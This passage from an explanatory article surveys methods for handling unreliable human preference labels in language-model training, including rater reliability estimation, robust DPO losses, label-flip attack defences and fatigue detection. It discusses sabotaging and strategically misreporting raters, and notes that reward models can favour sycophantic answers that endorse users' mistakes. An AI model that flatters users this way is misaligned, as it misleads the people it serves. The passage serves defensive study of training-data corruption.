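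The jump from 56% to 96% should make a developer cautious, because there was no new evidence between the rounds. Ana's and Ben's votes gained weight because they agreed with a label that those same votes had just changed. If Cal, Dee and Eli were right about the tenth comparison, the developer couldn't tell from the labels.

The method also depends on the assumption that raters are right more often than wrong. Raters who are right 90% of the time produce the same labels as raters who would be wrong 90% of the time if the truth were the opposite. Starting from the majority vote builds in the assumption that raters are mostly right. A developer can support this assumption with outside evidence. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026), which combines labels from two language models, starts from 400 labels made by people. It also adds small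 artificial counts that favour correct labels, so that a rater who happens to match every guess doesn't get an infinite weight.

Real raters are more likely to violate independence than the method's other assumptions. If several raters consult the same chatbot, the method will treat their matching labels as independent evidence and score those raters highly.

### Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization

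Huang and colleagues applied Dawid-Skene to chatbot training with Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO) (ICML 2026). RGPO estimates each rater's reliability, chooses the most probable label for each comparison, and gives disputed comparisons less weight in the DPO loss.

A rater in RGPO can prefer A, prefer B or call a tie. Instead of a single accuracy, each rater $j$ has a confusion matrix, a three-by-three table whose entry $C^{(j)}_{tk}$ is the probability that they give label $k$ when the true result is $t$. The table can show that someone makes a particular kind of mistake, such as calling a tie whenever the choice is hard. If $y_{ij}$ is rater $j$'s label for comparison $i$, the probability that the true result is $t$ is

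$$\gamma_{it} = \frac{\pi_t \prod_j C^{(j)}_{t,\,y_{ij}}}{\sum_{t'} \pi_{t'} \prod_j C^{(j)}_{t',\,y_{ij}}}$$

where $\pi_t$ is the estimated share of all comparisons with result $t$. The next step updates each confusion matrix:

$$C^{(j)}_{tk} \leftarrow \frac{\sum_i \gamma_{it}\,\mathbb{1}[y_{ij} = k]}{\sum_i \gamma_{it}}$$

This is the share of the time that rater $j$ gave label $k$, weighting each comparison by the probability that its true result was $t$. The two steps alternate until the estimates stop changing. They always improve the fit to the labels, but may reach only a local optimum.

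The reliability score $q_j$ is the average of the three diagonal entries of the matrix, which are the probabilities of recognising a win for A, a tie and a win for B. A rater who chooses at random among the three labels scores one third, as does one who always chooses A.

Ties count for a third of the score, even though RGPO drops every comparison it classes as a tie before it starts training. A rater who picks the better answer 90% of the time when there is one, but never labels a comparison a tie, scores 0.6. A rater who is right 70% of the time on each of the three outcomes scores 0.7, although their labels are less useful for training.

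### How much weight a disputed comparison keeps

Once the scores have settled, RGPO measures how far reliable raters agree on each comparison. It ignores ties and calculates $P$, the share of votes for A, with each vote counting in proportion to the rater's reliability. The weight of the comparison in the loss then depends on the entropy $H$, which is 1 for an even split and 0 for a unanimous vote:

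$$H = -P\log_2 P - (1-P)\log_2(1-P), \qquad s = 1 - H, \qquad \tilde{s} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\tanh\frac{s}{\lambda} + 1\right)$$

The number $\lambda$ controls how steeply the weight rises with agreement, and its default value is 1. For equally reliable raters, the formula gives these weights:

| Vote | Agreement $s$ | Weight in the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Even split | 0 | 0.50 |
| 3 to 2 | 0.03 | 0.51 |
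| 4 to 1 | 0.28 | 0.64 |
| Unanimous | 1 | 0.88 |

A comparison that divides raters evenly therefore gets a weight of one half, and a unanimous one gets less than twice that. This is hard to reconcile with Huang and colleagues' claim that disputed pairs get minimal weight. They also mention normalising the output to the range from 0 to 1. If they rescaled the weights so that the lowest became 0, an evenly split pair would have no weight. But the formula's values already lie between 0 and 1, so it isn't clear that they rescaled them this way.

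### The scores in two datasets

In MultiPref, RGPO scored 227 raters, who averaged 184 labels each. The mean reliability was 0.646, and most scores lay between 0.5 and 0.8. A few raters scored below 0.4, but Huang and colleagues found that most of these had very few labels. Someone who is right 65% of the time has nearly a one in four chance of getting at most two of their first five labels right. A developer who dismissed the lowest scorers would therefore mostly lose raters who had only just started.

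The HelpSteer2 scores ranged from 0.479 to 0.699, with a mean of 0.617. However, HelpSteer2 has no rater IDs. Huang and colleagues used each label's position in the list instead, so the six "raters" are six positions that many different people may have filled. They point out that the positions differ systematically, for example in how high the scores are, but this doesn't show that each position is one person. If a developer called in extra raters only when the first few disagreed, the later positions would score badly because they contained harder comparisons.

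### Does weighting by reliability improve the model?

Huang and colleagues trained two open models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with and without RGPO. They used DPO and two of its variants, IPO and SimPO. IPO aims for a fixed gap between the two answers, and SimPO doesn't use the starting model. An AI judge compared each model's answers with those of older GPT-4 models on two benchmarks. The table shows the change in win rate from adding RGPO, in percentage points, first on AlpacaEval 2 (corrected for answer length) and then on Arena-Hard.

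| | MultiPref, Llama | MultiPref, Qwen | HelpSteer2, Llama | HelpSteer2, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +2.8 / +2.9 | +1.1 / −1.1 | +3.0 / +1.7 | +2.1 / +2.1 |
| IPO | +0.9 / +1.2 | +1.3 / −0.4 | +0.1 / +1.8 | +0.6 / +2.1 |
| SimPO | +2.8 / +1.5 | +7.0 / +2.4 | +11.7 / +20.0 | +7.5 / +8.2 |

RGPO's gains are small for DPO and IPO and much larger for SimPO, but the largest gain only partly reversed a loss caused by ordinary SimPO. On HelpSteer2, ordinary SimPO reduced Llama's Arena-Hard win rate from 36.9% to 6.1%. RGPO raised it to 26.1%, which is still lower than with no preference training.

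Some of the smaller gains may be luck. When Huang and colleagues changed $\lambda$ from 2.5 to 3, each comparison's weight changed by at most 0.03, but the AlpacaEval win rate rose from 36.4% to 39.1%, about as much as RGPO's gain over DPO. They list only one random seed, so their results don't show how much win rates vary between otherwise identical runs.

The gain for DPO on MultiPref seems to come mostly from the re-estimated labels rather than the weights. Llama's AlpacaEval win rate was 35.6% with ordinary DPO, 35.8% with the weights alone, 37.5% with the re-estimated labels alone, and 38.3% with full RGPO. A harsher penalty on disputed pairs would not necessarily help. When Huang and colleagues used $s$ itself as the weight, so that evenly split pairs had zero weight, the win rate fell to 35.5%.

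Re-estimating the labels also raised the share of comparisons counted as ties in MultiPref from 12% to 29%, which left 19% fewer pairs for training. (Huang and colleagues credit RGPO with making training more efficient, but the time per pass through the data fell by the same 19%.) The improvement might therefore come from dropping disputed pairs, which a developer can do by counting votes, without knowing which raters are reliable.

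In the paper, RGPO beat a filter that removed labels whose raters had said they were unsure or guessing, by 38.3% to 36.1%. But that filter removed only 4% of individual labels, so it was a much milder intervention than RGPO. A better test would drop as many pairs as RGPO does, choosing those with the most evenly divided votes.

### Raters who err mainly on close comparisons

Dawid-Skene assumes that a rater is as likely to make a mistake on an obvious comparison as on a close one. Huang and colleagues argue that their scores still account for difficulty, but this is only partly true. If the method estimates that A and B are equally likely to be better, the comparison adds half a success and half a failure to each rater's record. A rater given mostly close comparisons will therefore tend to get a lower score than an equally good rater given easier ones.

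The alternative is to put the rater into the Bradley-Terry model. Each person gets a rationality parameter $\beta_j$, which works like the consistency term in the formula for stress but differs between people rather than between states:

$$P(\text{rater } j \text{ chooses A over B}) = \sigma\big(\beta_j\,[r(x,A) - r(x,B)]\big)$$

A rater with $\beta_j = 0$ chooses at random. With $\beta_j = 2$, they choose the better answer 88% of the time when it scores 1 point higher and 60% of the time when it scores 0.2 higher. With $\beta_j = 0.5$, these rates drop to 62% and 52%. Mistakes now occur mostly on close comparisons, so a rater who is assigned many of them no longer looks careless.

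This model also doesn't need several labels on the same comparison, because the reward model connects similar comparisons. But the estimates depend on the reward model being roughly right. The labels also determine only the product of $\beta_j$ and the score gap, so doubling every $\beta_j$ and halving every score leaves the predictions unchanged. And the formula fits some raters badly. A rater who judges well but labels one comparison in ten without reading it will make mistakes on obvious comparisons, where a high $\beta_j$ predicts almost none.

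### Expertise that depends on the topic

A rater may know contract law and nothing about medicine, so Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022), in *The Expertise Problem*, let $\beta$ depend on the question as well as the person. They trained simulated robots on feedback from four artificial teachers, each an expert on a different part of the task. Asking the best teacher for each question, rather than one at random, raised the final reward from 259 to 890 on a walking task and from 396 to 756 on a balancing task, though the balancing results varied widely over only five runs. The experiment shows how useful it would be to know each teacher's expertise, but it doesn't test a way to find this out because the algorithm was given the information in advance.

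Liu, Shi and Sun (2024), in *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, estimated topic expertise from real labels. They took 42,306 comparisons from PRISM and sorted the questions into 22 topics. A separate parameter $\beta_j^{(k)}$ for each rater $j$ and topic $k$ would have meant 33,000 parameters for PRISM's 1,500 participants, so they first pooled the participants into 14 groups. The estimates therefore describe groups, and an unreliable person's labels would be averaged with those of the rest of their group.

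To fix the scale, they set every group's parameter for the first topic to 1, although setting one parameter would have been enough. Setting all 14 assumes that the groups are equally reliable on that topic. If they aren't, the error carries over into the comparison between groups on every other topic.

### Choosing whom to ask

Reliability estimates can also guide the collection of new labels. *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2023) studied a system that at each step either acts on what it knows or asks a rater of its choice, who may charge for the answer. In simulations of recommending research papers, choosing the rater led to better recommendations and more accurate scores than picking one at random.

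The most reliable rater isn't always the most informative one. Someone who never makes mistakes chooses the better answer every time, whether it is better by 1 point or by 3, so their choices reveal only the order. A rater with $\beta_j = 0.5$ chooses the better answer 62% of the time when the gap is 1 point and 82% when it is 3, so how often they err indicates the size of the gap. But if a rater is too noisy, the size of the gap becomes hard to detect. Freedman and colleagues give the example of a professor with a $\beta$ of 0.01, who would choose the better kind of paper 50.25% of the time with a gap of 1 and 50.75% with a gap of 3. Noticing that difference would take tens of thousands of questions.

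Choosing raters helped little with PRISM's real preferences. Liu, Shi and Sun allowed each strategy 5,000 labels, then used the resulting reward model to pick one of the two to four answers to each question. They compared the strategies by the scores, out of 100, that people had given the chosen answers.

| What the strategy chose | Average score, labels in batches of 50 | Average score, labels in batches of 100 |
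|---|---|---|
| Neither questions nor raters | 68.7 | 69.3 |
| Raters only | 69.3 | 69.1 |
| Questions only | 68.4 | 68.4 |
| Both | 69.7 | 69.8 |

Choosing both was best each time, but it beat random selection by at most a point. Choosing only the raters helped slightly in one case and not in the other. Larger benefits may require estimating each person's expertise, which would take many more labels per person.

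### Missing records, minority tastes and bad hours

Dawid-Skene needs rater IDs, as most of these methods do, but it also needs several people to label the same comparisons because it scores each rater against the others. According to Huang and colleagues, very few public preference datasets contain several judgements of each comparison, and many don't identify the raters. A company with its own records may be better placed, but it still has to pay for the extra labels. Four labels on each comparison, as in MultiPref, cost as much as single labels on four times as many comparisons.

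Even with complete records, a reliability score can count a minority taste as error. Suppose 70% of raters like brief answers, 30% like thorough ones, and this difference decides one comparison in five. On the other four, everyone is right 90% of the time. If the method treats the majority's taste as the truth, a rater who reliably chooses thorough answers will match it only about 10% of the time on the comparisons that taste decides. Their measured accuracy is then 74% overall, and their weight is 1.05 instead of 2.20. They count for less than half as much as other raters on every comparison, including those decided by a factual error, which they spot as often as anyone.

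The models cannot avoid this because they assume that everyone shares one underlying preference. Freedman and colleagues deliberately set aside cases in which people hold different values. Huang and colleagues describe their "true preference" as a statistical summary rather than an objectively correct answer, but their model still gives less weight to raters who depart from that summary.

A developer could instead estimate a separate preference for each group or person. Liu and colleagues argue in their survey that the main statistical difficulty is deciding whether to estimate an average preference, a group's, an individual's, or some compromise among them. Until the developer decides, it isn't clear what a rater's reliability should measure, and there can be good reasons to keep dissenting labels.

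A single score also averages a rater's good and bad hours. Suppose a rater is right 90% of the time for the first six hours of a shift and 60% of the time for the last two, when they are tired. Their overall accuracy is 82.5%, which gives all of their labels a weight of 1.55. The labels from the first six hours should have a weight of 2.20 and those from the last two only 0.41, so the method gives the early labels too little weight and the late ones almost four times the weight they should have.

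## Can a model be trained well without knowing which labels are wrong?

A developer who can't tell which labels are wrong can still train a good model if the errors are random and they know roughly how common the errors are. The usual approach is to change the loss so that wrong labels affect training less, which requires neither rater IDs nor repeated judgements. But when the errors cluster on one kind of prompt, some of these methods can do worse than ordinary DPO.

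### Label smoothing

If a comparison has only one label, ordinary DPO can always lower its loss by widening the score gap, even when the label is wrong. Label smoothing limits the gap. It assumes that every label has the same chance $\varepsilon$ of being wrong, and mixes in some of the loss for the opposite label. If $L$ is the ordinary loss on the recorded label and $L'$ is the loss with the two answers swapped, the smoothed loss is

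$$L_{\text{smooth}} = (1-\varepsilon)\,L + \varepsilon\,L'$$

Eric Mitchell, one of the researchers behind DPO, described this version, called conservative DPO (cDPO), in 2023. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.2, the loss on a single label is smallest when the model gives the recorded choice an 80% chance, which corresponds to a score gap of about 1.4.

Smoothing prevents overconfidence but doesn't undo the errors. Suppose 90% of careful raters would choose A, and random mistakes reverse 20% of all labels. A is then preferred in 74% of the labels, and ordinary DPO would learn that share if it had enough labels. Smoothing at the same 20% rate lowers the share further, to 64%.

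### Robust DPO

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, subtract the opposite loss instead of adding it, then rescale the result:

$$L_{\text{robust}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,L - \varepsilon\,L'}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

With a 20% flip rate, the denominator is 0.6 and the loss becomes $1.33L - 0.33L'$. To see why this works, take a comparison whose correct label has the loss $L$. The record is right 80% of the time and reversed 20% of the time, so the average loss is

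$$0.8\,(1.33L - 0.33L') + 0.2\,(1.33L' - 0.33L) = L$$

The $L'$ terms cancel, leaving the loss the developer would have had with perfect labels. In the example above, robust DPO would recover the original 90%.

The correction doesn't reduce the effect of a wrong label. Suppose every careful rater would choose A, and the model already scores A 2 units above B. The table shows how strongly each label pushes the scores toward the option it favors, and the average effect on the gap when 20% of labels are wrong.

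| Loss | Correct label | Flipped label | Average effect on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0.12 | 0.88 | −0.08 |
| Smoothed (cDPO) | −0.08 | 0.68 | −0.20 |
| Robust DPO | 0.45 | 1.21 | +0.12 |

With perfect labels, ordinary DPO would widen the gap with a force of 0.12. Robust DPO produces the same force by adding 0.33 to the force of every label, which widens the gap on balance because correct labels outnumber flipped ones four to one.

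Correcting for wrong labels makes the estimate noisier. For a simplified class of models, Chowdhury and colleagues' analysis implies that robust DPO needs about $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many labels as DPO needs with clean data, which is 2.8 times as many at a 20% flip rate and 25 times as many at 40%. Robust DPO's extra push toward the labeled preference also never fades, however confident the model becomes. If each comparison has only one label, a flexible model can keep lowering the loss by widening the gap between the two responses, so the developer has to limit training in some other way.

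In their main test, Chowdhury and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large, a small older model, to write positive film reviews. They used 10,000 comparisons, kept only pairs with a clear winner according to a sentiment classifier, and reversed 40% of the labels at random. The classifier scored the resulting reviews from 0 to 1. Ordinary DPO reached 0.88, cDPO reached 0.83, and robust DPO reached 0.99, which matched DPO trained on clean labels. When they trained a separate reward model instead, smoothing did help: it raised the score from 0.78 to 0.87, and the robust loss raised it to 0.94.

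### When the assumed error rate is wrong

Chowdhury and colleagues assume that the developer knows the flip rate, but suggest choosing it by cross-validation in practice. The rate could be hard to estimate. According to *ROPO* (2024), which proposes another robust loss, many studies have observed noise levels between 20% and 40%.

If answer A's recorded share is $q$, robust DPO converts it to

$$\frac{q-\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

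Suppose 60% of careful raters prefer A and 10% of labels are wrong, so A's recorded share is 58%. A developer who assumes a 20% error rate will correct this to 63%. If 30% of labels are wrong, the same assumption gives 57%. Both estimates miss the true 60%, but they still correctly rank A first, as would estimates based on any assumed error rate below 50%.

The problem is worse when preferences are strong. If 90% of careful raters prefer A and 10% of labels are wrong, the recorded share is 82%, which the same developer would correct to 103%. A probability can't exceed 100%, so training keeps widening the gap between the scores of A and B.

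### When errors cluster on one kind of prompt

An error rate that is correct overall can still be badly wrong for particular prompts. Suppose raters make no mistakes on three quarters of the prompts but reverse 80% of their labels on the rest, perhaps because the answers are long and they judge by the opening lines. The overall error rate is then 20%. On the difficult prompts, an answer that 90% of careful raters prefer is chosen only 26% of the time. Robust DPO, applying the 20% rate to every prompt, adjusts this to 10%, which makes the model more confident in the wrong answer than ordinary DPO would.

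In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested errors that depend on the content. They reversed labels according to features such as answer length, then measured how often each trained model correctly ordered test pairs whose labels were left unchanged. The table shows the results with 40% of labels reversed.

| Dataset and model | DPO | cDPO | Robust DPO | FA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
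| UltraFeedback, Pythia-1B | 51.9% | 53.9% | 47.7% | 70.8% |
| HH Golden, Pythia-1B | 58.6% | 60.9% | 56.8% | 98.8% |
| UltraFeedback, Llama-3.1-8B | 65.0% | 65.7% | 64.0% | 78.9% |
| UltraFeedback, Mistral-7B | 62.1% | 63.2% | 63.1% | 78.5% |

At this rate, robust DPO did worse than ordinary DPO in three of the four tests. With 10% to 30% of labels reversed, it was more accurate than ordinary DPO every time, though sometimes by less than a point. The last column is Xu and colleagues' own method, flipping-aware DPO, which estimates a separate flip probability $\varepsilon_x$ for each comparison. If $p$ is the probability the model gives to the recorded choice, the loss is

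$$-\log\big[(1-\varepsilon_x)\,p + \varepsilon_x\,(1-p)\big]$$

Unlike robust DPO, this loss gives a suspicious label less weight. When $\varepsilon_x$ is 0.2, a label that contradicts a gap of 2 has a weight of 0.23 instead of 0.88. If $\varepsilon_x$ is above 0.5, training pushes the scores in the opposite direction from the label.

The large gains come from a test that favoured FA-DPO, because Xu and colleagues generated the errors with the same kind of formula that FA-DPO uses to estimate them, and also gave it length features. Without added errors, FA-DPO improved Pythia's accuracy on UltraFeedback from 68.2% to 73.1%, but its win rate was almost unchanged (66.9% compared with 67.0%).

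FA-DPO also cannot represent a rater who always picks the shorter answer. Its length features are the average length of the two answers and the size of the difference between their lengths, so they don't record which answer is longer. They can still represent raters who make more mistakes on long answers.

### A correction for each comparison

R3M, from Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, assumes that most labels are sound and a few are badly wrong. It adds a correction $\delta_i$ to the Bradley-Terry formula for each comparison:

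$$P(y_w \text{ chosen over } y_l) = \sigma\big(r(x_i,y_w) - r(x_i,y_l) + \delta_i\big)$$

A positive correction accounts for the recorded choice without raising the winner's score. If corrections were free, they could explain every label and the reward model would learn nothing, so R3M charges a penalty of $\lambda$ for each unit of correction. For given scores, the best correction is

$$\delta_i = \max\left\{\log\left(\frac{1}{\lambda} - 1\right) - \big[r(x_i,y_w) - r(x_i,y_l)\big],\; 0\right\}$$

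When $\lambda$ is 0.5, the logarithm is zero, so a label gets a correction whenever the model scores the recorded winner below the loser. If the winner scores 2 units lower, the correction is 2 and the label's weight falls from 0.88 to 0.5. In general, no label's weight can exceed $\lambda$.

Bukharin and colleagues prove that the scores can be as accurate as with clean data if the corrupted labels are few enough, which requires their number to grow more slowly than the dataset. If 10% of labels are wrong no matter how many the developer collects, part of the error bound never shrinks. The proof also provides little information about the corrections, because it sets the penalty so high that every correction stays at zero. The method is then equivalent to ordinary training with bounded scores.

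Bukharin and colleagues trained Llama-2 7B on existing human labels without adding errors, then had Claude 3 Sonnet compare its answers with the starting model's on 800 prompts. Their method, R3M, raised the win rate from 59.9% to 64.1% for dialogue and from 57.7% to 62.1% for summaries. With 800 prompts, chance can move each of these figures by about 3 points.

R3M applied corrections to 1.2% of the dialogue labels and 10.8% of the summary labels. Claude 3's judgments matched those labels less often than the rest, so the corrections seem to find doubtful labels. But a lower $\lambda$ would have flagged more labels in both datasets, so these percentages don't estimate how many labels are wrong.

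### Filtering by a committee of reward models

A developer can also remove labels that contradict an existing model. Bukharin and colleagues tried this as a comparison. They trained one model on all the data, dropped the pairs where it didn't clearly rank the labeled winner above the other response, then trained again. The win rate for summaries rose to 62.6%, slightly above R3M's, but for dialogue it fell to 55.1%, below ordinary DPO.

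A committee of reward models is less affected by the quirks of any one model. In 2024, Min-Hsuan Yeh and colleagues checked Anthropic's public preference data against such a committee and found that few or none of its models agreed with over a quarter of the labels. They took this as a sign of unreliable human feedback.

The rate at which raters and the committee disagree isn't enough to determine who was wrong. Suppose each is right 85% of the time and they make mistakes independently. They will disagree on 25.5% of comparisons, and the human label will be correct in half of those. If one group is instead right 95% of the time and they disagree on 25% of comparisons, the other group is wrong in about 84% of the disagreements, whichever group that is.

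Many disagreements may involve no mistake. Aouad and colleagues' simulated raters followed the Bradley-Terry model exactly and still contradicted the reference scores a third of the time. Real data show a similar pattern. In *PORT*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) compared a reward model with the recorded choices on 128 pairs from Anthropic's data. The two disagreed on 29% of the pairs overall, a rate similar to that of Yeh and colleagues' committee. They disagreed on 17% of the pairs that the untrained policy already separated clearly and on 41% of the others.

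Committee members can also share a bias. Shapira and colleagues found that, on some factual prompts, public reward models tended to favour responses that endorsed the user's mistake. A committee of such models could outvote a rater who rightly preferred the correction, and filtering would then make the data more sycophantic.

A developer could find out how much of the disagreement is human error by having qualified people judge a mix of disputed and undisputed pairs without seeing either verdict. Testing the filtered model with another reward model wouldn't settle the matter, because that reward model might share the committee's bias.

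### How the methods rank in 2026

Zhu and colleagues compared ten training methods on AlpacaFarm, a public set of instructions, with 30% of labels reversed at random. GPT judged the answers. The table shows the win rates for eight of the methods.

| Method | What it changes | LLaMA2-7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Nothing | 56.8% | 46.3% |
| cDPO | Smooths every label | 60.5% | 46.9% |
| fDPO | Filters the data | 60.7% | 48.7% |
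| Dr.DPO | Weights each pair | 61.6% | 52.5% |
| Robust DPO | Corrects for a known flip rate | 62.1% | 50.4% |
| β-DPO | Adjusts the drift penalty during training | 63.2% | 50.2% |
| SamS | Selects pairs during training | 64.8% | 53.8% |
| PORT | Weights each word or word fragment | 67.6% | 53.6% |

Zhu and colleagues' own method, PORT, gives different parts of an answer different weights, because a rejected answer can contain sound reasoning and a preferred one can contain a mistake.

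Robust DPO beat ordinary DPO by 4 to 5 points here. Zhu and colleagues reversed 30% of the labels at random. Robust DPO assumes random reversals, and the rate was below the 40% at which it fell behind in most of Xu and colleagues' tests. Methods that respond to individual pairs, such as SamS and Dr.DPO, did well on both models, but Xu and colleagues didn't test them on errors that depend on content. Neither comparison includes R3M.

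Zhu and colleagues also compared two kinds of error on Anthropic's harmlessness data. When the errors were random, Dr.DPO raised the share of safe answers from 38% to 48%, and PORT raised it to 53%. When the errors fell mainly on close pairs, as real errors probably do, the methods still helped but by less, reaching 44% and 49%.

In both papers, the researchers' own method ranked at or near the top, which is common when people tune and test their own work. Both papers also treated the original labels as correct, including any that were already wrong.

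### Raters who want a particular result

A dishonest rater may aim for a particular outcome, unlike the contractor who sabotaged training by choosing the worst answers. Economists call a method strategyproof if nobody can get a result they like better by misreporting their preferences.

Making a method strategyproof, so that no rater can gain by misreporting their preferences, can greatly reduce average satisfaction. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) study a model in which each of $k$ raters has their own scores and the developer wants to maximise average satisfaction. They prove that a single strategic rater can make one existing method perform almost arbitrarily badly in the worst case. However, they also prove that any fully strategyproof method can achieve at most $1/k$ of the best possible average satisfaction in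 the worst case, or a tenth with ten raters. The proof uses a classic theorem that a strategyproof voting rule must either always follow one fixed voter or always choose between the same two options.

To avoid this limit, Kleine Buening and colleagues settle for approximate strategyproofness. They estimate each rater's scores separately, then take the median score for each feature of an answer. If five raters value a feature at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 100, the average is 22 but the median is 3, so the last rater gains nothing by exaggerating.

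The median also ignores sincere intensity. If three raters don't care about a feature and two value it at 5, the median is zero. The guarantee assumes that scores depend linearly on known features, and it requires many labels from each rater. If the developer doubles the number of raters, each has to supply about four times as many labels to keep one part of the error from growing. Kleine Buening and colleagues didn't test the method on a language model.

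*Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Hao and Duan, 2024) instead reduces the influence of raters whose predictions prove less accurate over time. Each rater reports the probability that one answer is better than another. A rater who believes this probability is 70% expects a squared error of 0.21 if they report 70% and 0.30 if they report 100%, so they can expect to lose influence by exaggerating.

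This works only if the developer later learns which answer really was better. Hao and Duan propose learning this from customers' experience, but that rewards raters for predicting what customers will like. A rater who expected customers to prefer flattery would gain influence by endorsing flattering answers. Hao and Duan tested the scheme only with randomly generated preferences.

Other defences limit the harm from reversed labels, whatever the motive behind them. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) describes a method in which the developer sets an upper limit $K$ on the number of reversed labels. The method removes the $K$ comparisons that would affect training most if their labels had been reversed, without trying to find out whether they were. A gentler version gives these comparisons less weight instead of removing them.

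For simple models, Yang and colleagues prove a limit on how much the reversed labels can distort training. One part of the limit accounts for the clean data that the method discards, and the other for the reversed labels that remain. The guarantee no longer holds if $K$ is too low, but setting it too high discards more good data, starting with the comparisons whose answers differ most. In one test with $K$ at 30%, the method discarded 48,000 of 160,000 comparisons. When fewer labels were wrong, the defence could do more harm than it prevented.

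### What a flagged label reveals

Smoothing and robust DPO treat every label alike, so they don't help a developer find the bad ones. R3M's corrections, FA-DPO's flip probabilities and a committee's votes single out particular labels, which can greatly reduce the number a developer has to check. For example, Anthropic's dialogue data contain over 170,000 comparisons, and the 1.2% that R3M singles out would be about 2,000.

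None of these signals shows why a label looks wrong. *RE-PO*, another robust training method, counts annotator errors, inconsistent instructions, differences in expertise, low effort and hostile feedback all as "label noise". R3M's correction depends only on the penalty and the score gap, so it would be the same for an exhausted rater who skipped the second paragraph, a rater who knew nothing about the drug, and a nurse who noticed a dangerous dose that everyone else had missed. FA-DPO adds details such as length, but these describe the answers rather than the person judging them.

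If the developer kept rater IDs and timestamps, they could check whether the flagged labels come mostly from one person or one part of the working day. Even then, someone would have to read the nurse's label to find out that it was right.

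## Can a rater's temporary stress or fatigue be detected?

A developer can often detect that a rater has started to work differently by comparing the rater's recent labels and timing with earlier ones. Showing that stress or fatigue caused the change is much harder, because new prompts, practice and boredom can cause the same changes. Researchers have proposed several signals but have tested them mostly on simulated raters or on other kinds of work.

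### The same comparison at different hours

The most direct check is to show someone the same comparison twice, once when they are rested and once late in a shift. Existing repeat tests weren't designed for this. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* repeated comparisons on two dates, but didn't compare people when they were rested and when they were tired. People repeated 68% of their choices, which shows how often they change them without any known strain.

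Suppose a rested rater picks the answer they usually prefer 80% of the time, and a tired one 70%. Two rested judgements then agree 68% of the time, and a rested and a tired one agree 62%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, a developer would need about 1,000 repeated comparisons of each kind. A rater who makes 100 labels a day, 5% of them repeats, would take more than a year to supply them. A team of 100 would take about four days. A developer can therefore use repeats to detect that a team becomes less consistent late in the day, but not whether one person was tired on a particular afternoon.

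The direction in which choices change also matters. On comparisons where rested raters are evenly split between a comforting answer and a practical one, tired raters who are only guessing more will switch in both directions equally. If most switches are towards the comforting answer, their judgement has shifted systematically.

Repeated questions can mislead in both directions. A rater who remembers their first choice may repeat it out of habit, which hides any change in their judgment. A rater who has read new instructions in the meantime may have good reason to choose differently.

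### Drift during a session or a project

With rater IDs and timestamps, a developer can look for gradual changes in a rater's choices without repeating any comparisons. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest checking whether choices vary with proxies for strain, such as session length, after accounting for the topic, the model version that wrote the answers and any change in the instructions. If the drift disappears after these adjustments, that would be evidence that strain didn't cause it.

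The most detailed recent example is *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, in which three students labelled the sentiment of 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a language of South Africa and Botswana. Their agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, fell from 0.92 in the first full batch to 0.60 in the seventh. With five possible labels, this means that two students gave the same label to about 94% of tweets in the first full batch and about 68% in the seventh.

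The sharpest fall in agreement, from 0.82 to 0.64, came in a batch that overlapped with the end of a university quarter, when students have many tests and deadlines. Stress is therefore a plausible cause, but nobody measured it. The best predictor of agreement was how close together in time the students labelled a tweet. Agreement was 0.98 for tweets that all three labelled within a minute of one another and 0.65 for tweets they labelled more than a day apart.

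The researchers suggest that people working at the same time have similar energy levels and draw the line between labels in similar places. Alternatively, the students may have talked to one another. They were supposed to work independently and couldn't see one another's labels, but all three labelled each of 901 tweets within the same minute, which suggests that they often worked side by side. If they did confer, the later figures may partly show how much they agreed when each judged alone.

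There is little comparable evidence about preferences. Du (2025) reports in *Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation* that quality fell by 0.08 an hour when raters made simple choices between two answers. But only five people used that format, and Du doesn't define the measure of quality, so the figure is a poor guide to how quickly raters tire.

A developer can make drift easier to interpret by showing prompts in random order. If hard or upsetting comparisons are as likely to come early as late, a change in the rater's judgments over the day can't be due to the prompts.

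### Long runs of the same label

A rater who has stopped thinking may give the same label repeatedly. The Setswana students' average run of identical labels lengthened from about 1.4 to as much as 1.9 as their agreement fell, though the increase was clear for only two of the three students.

Runs also occur by chance. If a careful annotator labels texts in random order and gives label $k$ a share $p_k$ of the time, the average run length is approximately

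$$\frac{1}{1 - \sum_k p_k^2}$$

In the final Setswana data, about 15% of tweets are positive, 42% negative and 43% neutral, which gives an average run of 1.6, in the middle of the range the students produced. If a later batch contained 60% neutral, 35% negative and 5% positive tweets, the average would rise to 1.9 with no loss of attention.

Stress or fatigue is easier to detect in preference labels because a developer can randomise which answer appears on the left. A careful rater should then choose each side about half the time, and a run of ten or more choices on one side should occur about once in 1,000 labels. Several such runs in one afternoon would be suspicious. However, a rater who always picks the shorter answer produces no unusual runs of left or right, so the developer also has to look for runs of shorter answers, or of any other shortcut a tired rater might use.

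### Why strong preferences come fast

Response time is the signal with the most developed theory. People usually decide faster when one option is clearly better. The drift-diffusion model explains this by treating a decision as a build-up of evidence. As a rater compares answers A and B, the evidence moves up when something favours A and down when something favours B, with random fluctuations. The rater chooses when it reaches a threshold in either direction. If A is much better, the evidence climbs steadily and usually reaches the threshold sooner than when the answers are close and the evidence wanders up and down.

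Let $d$ be the difference between the answers' scores and $a$ the distance to either threshold. In the version that Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, use, the probability of choosing A and the average decision time are

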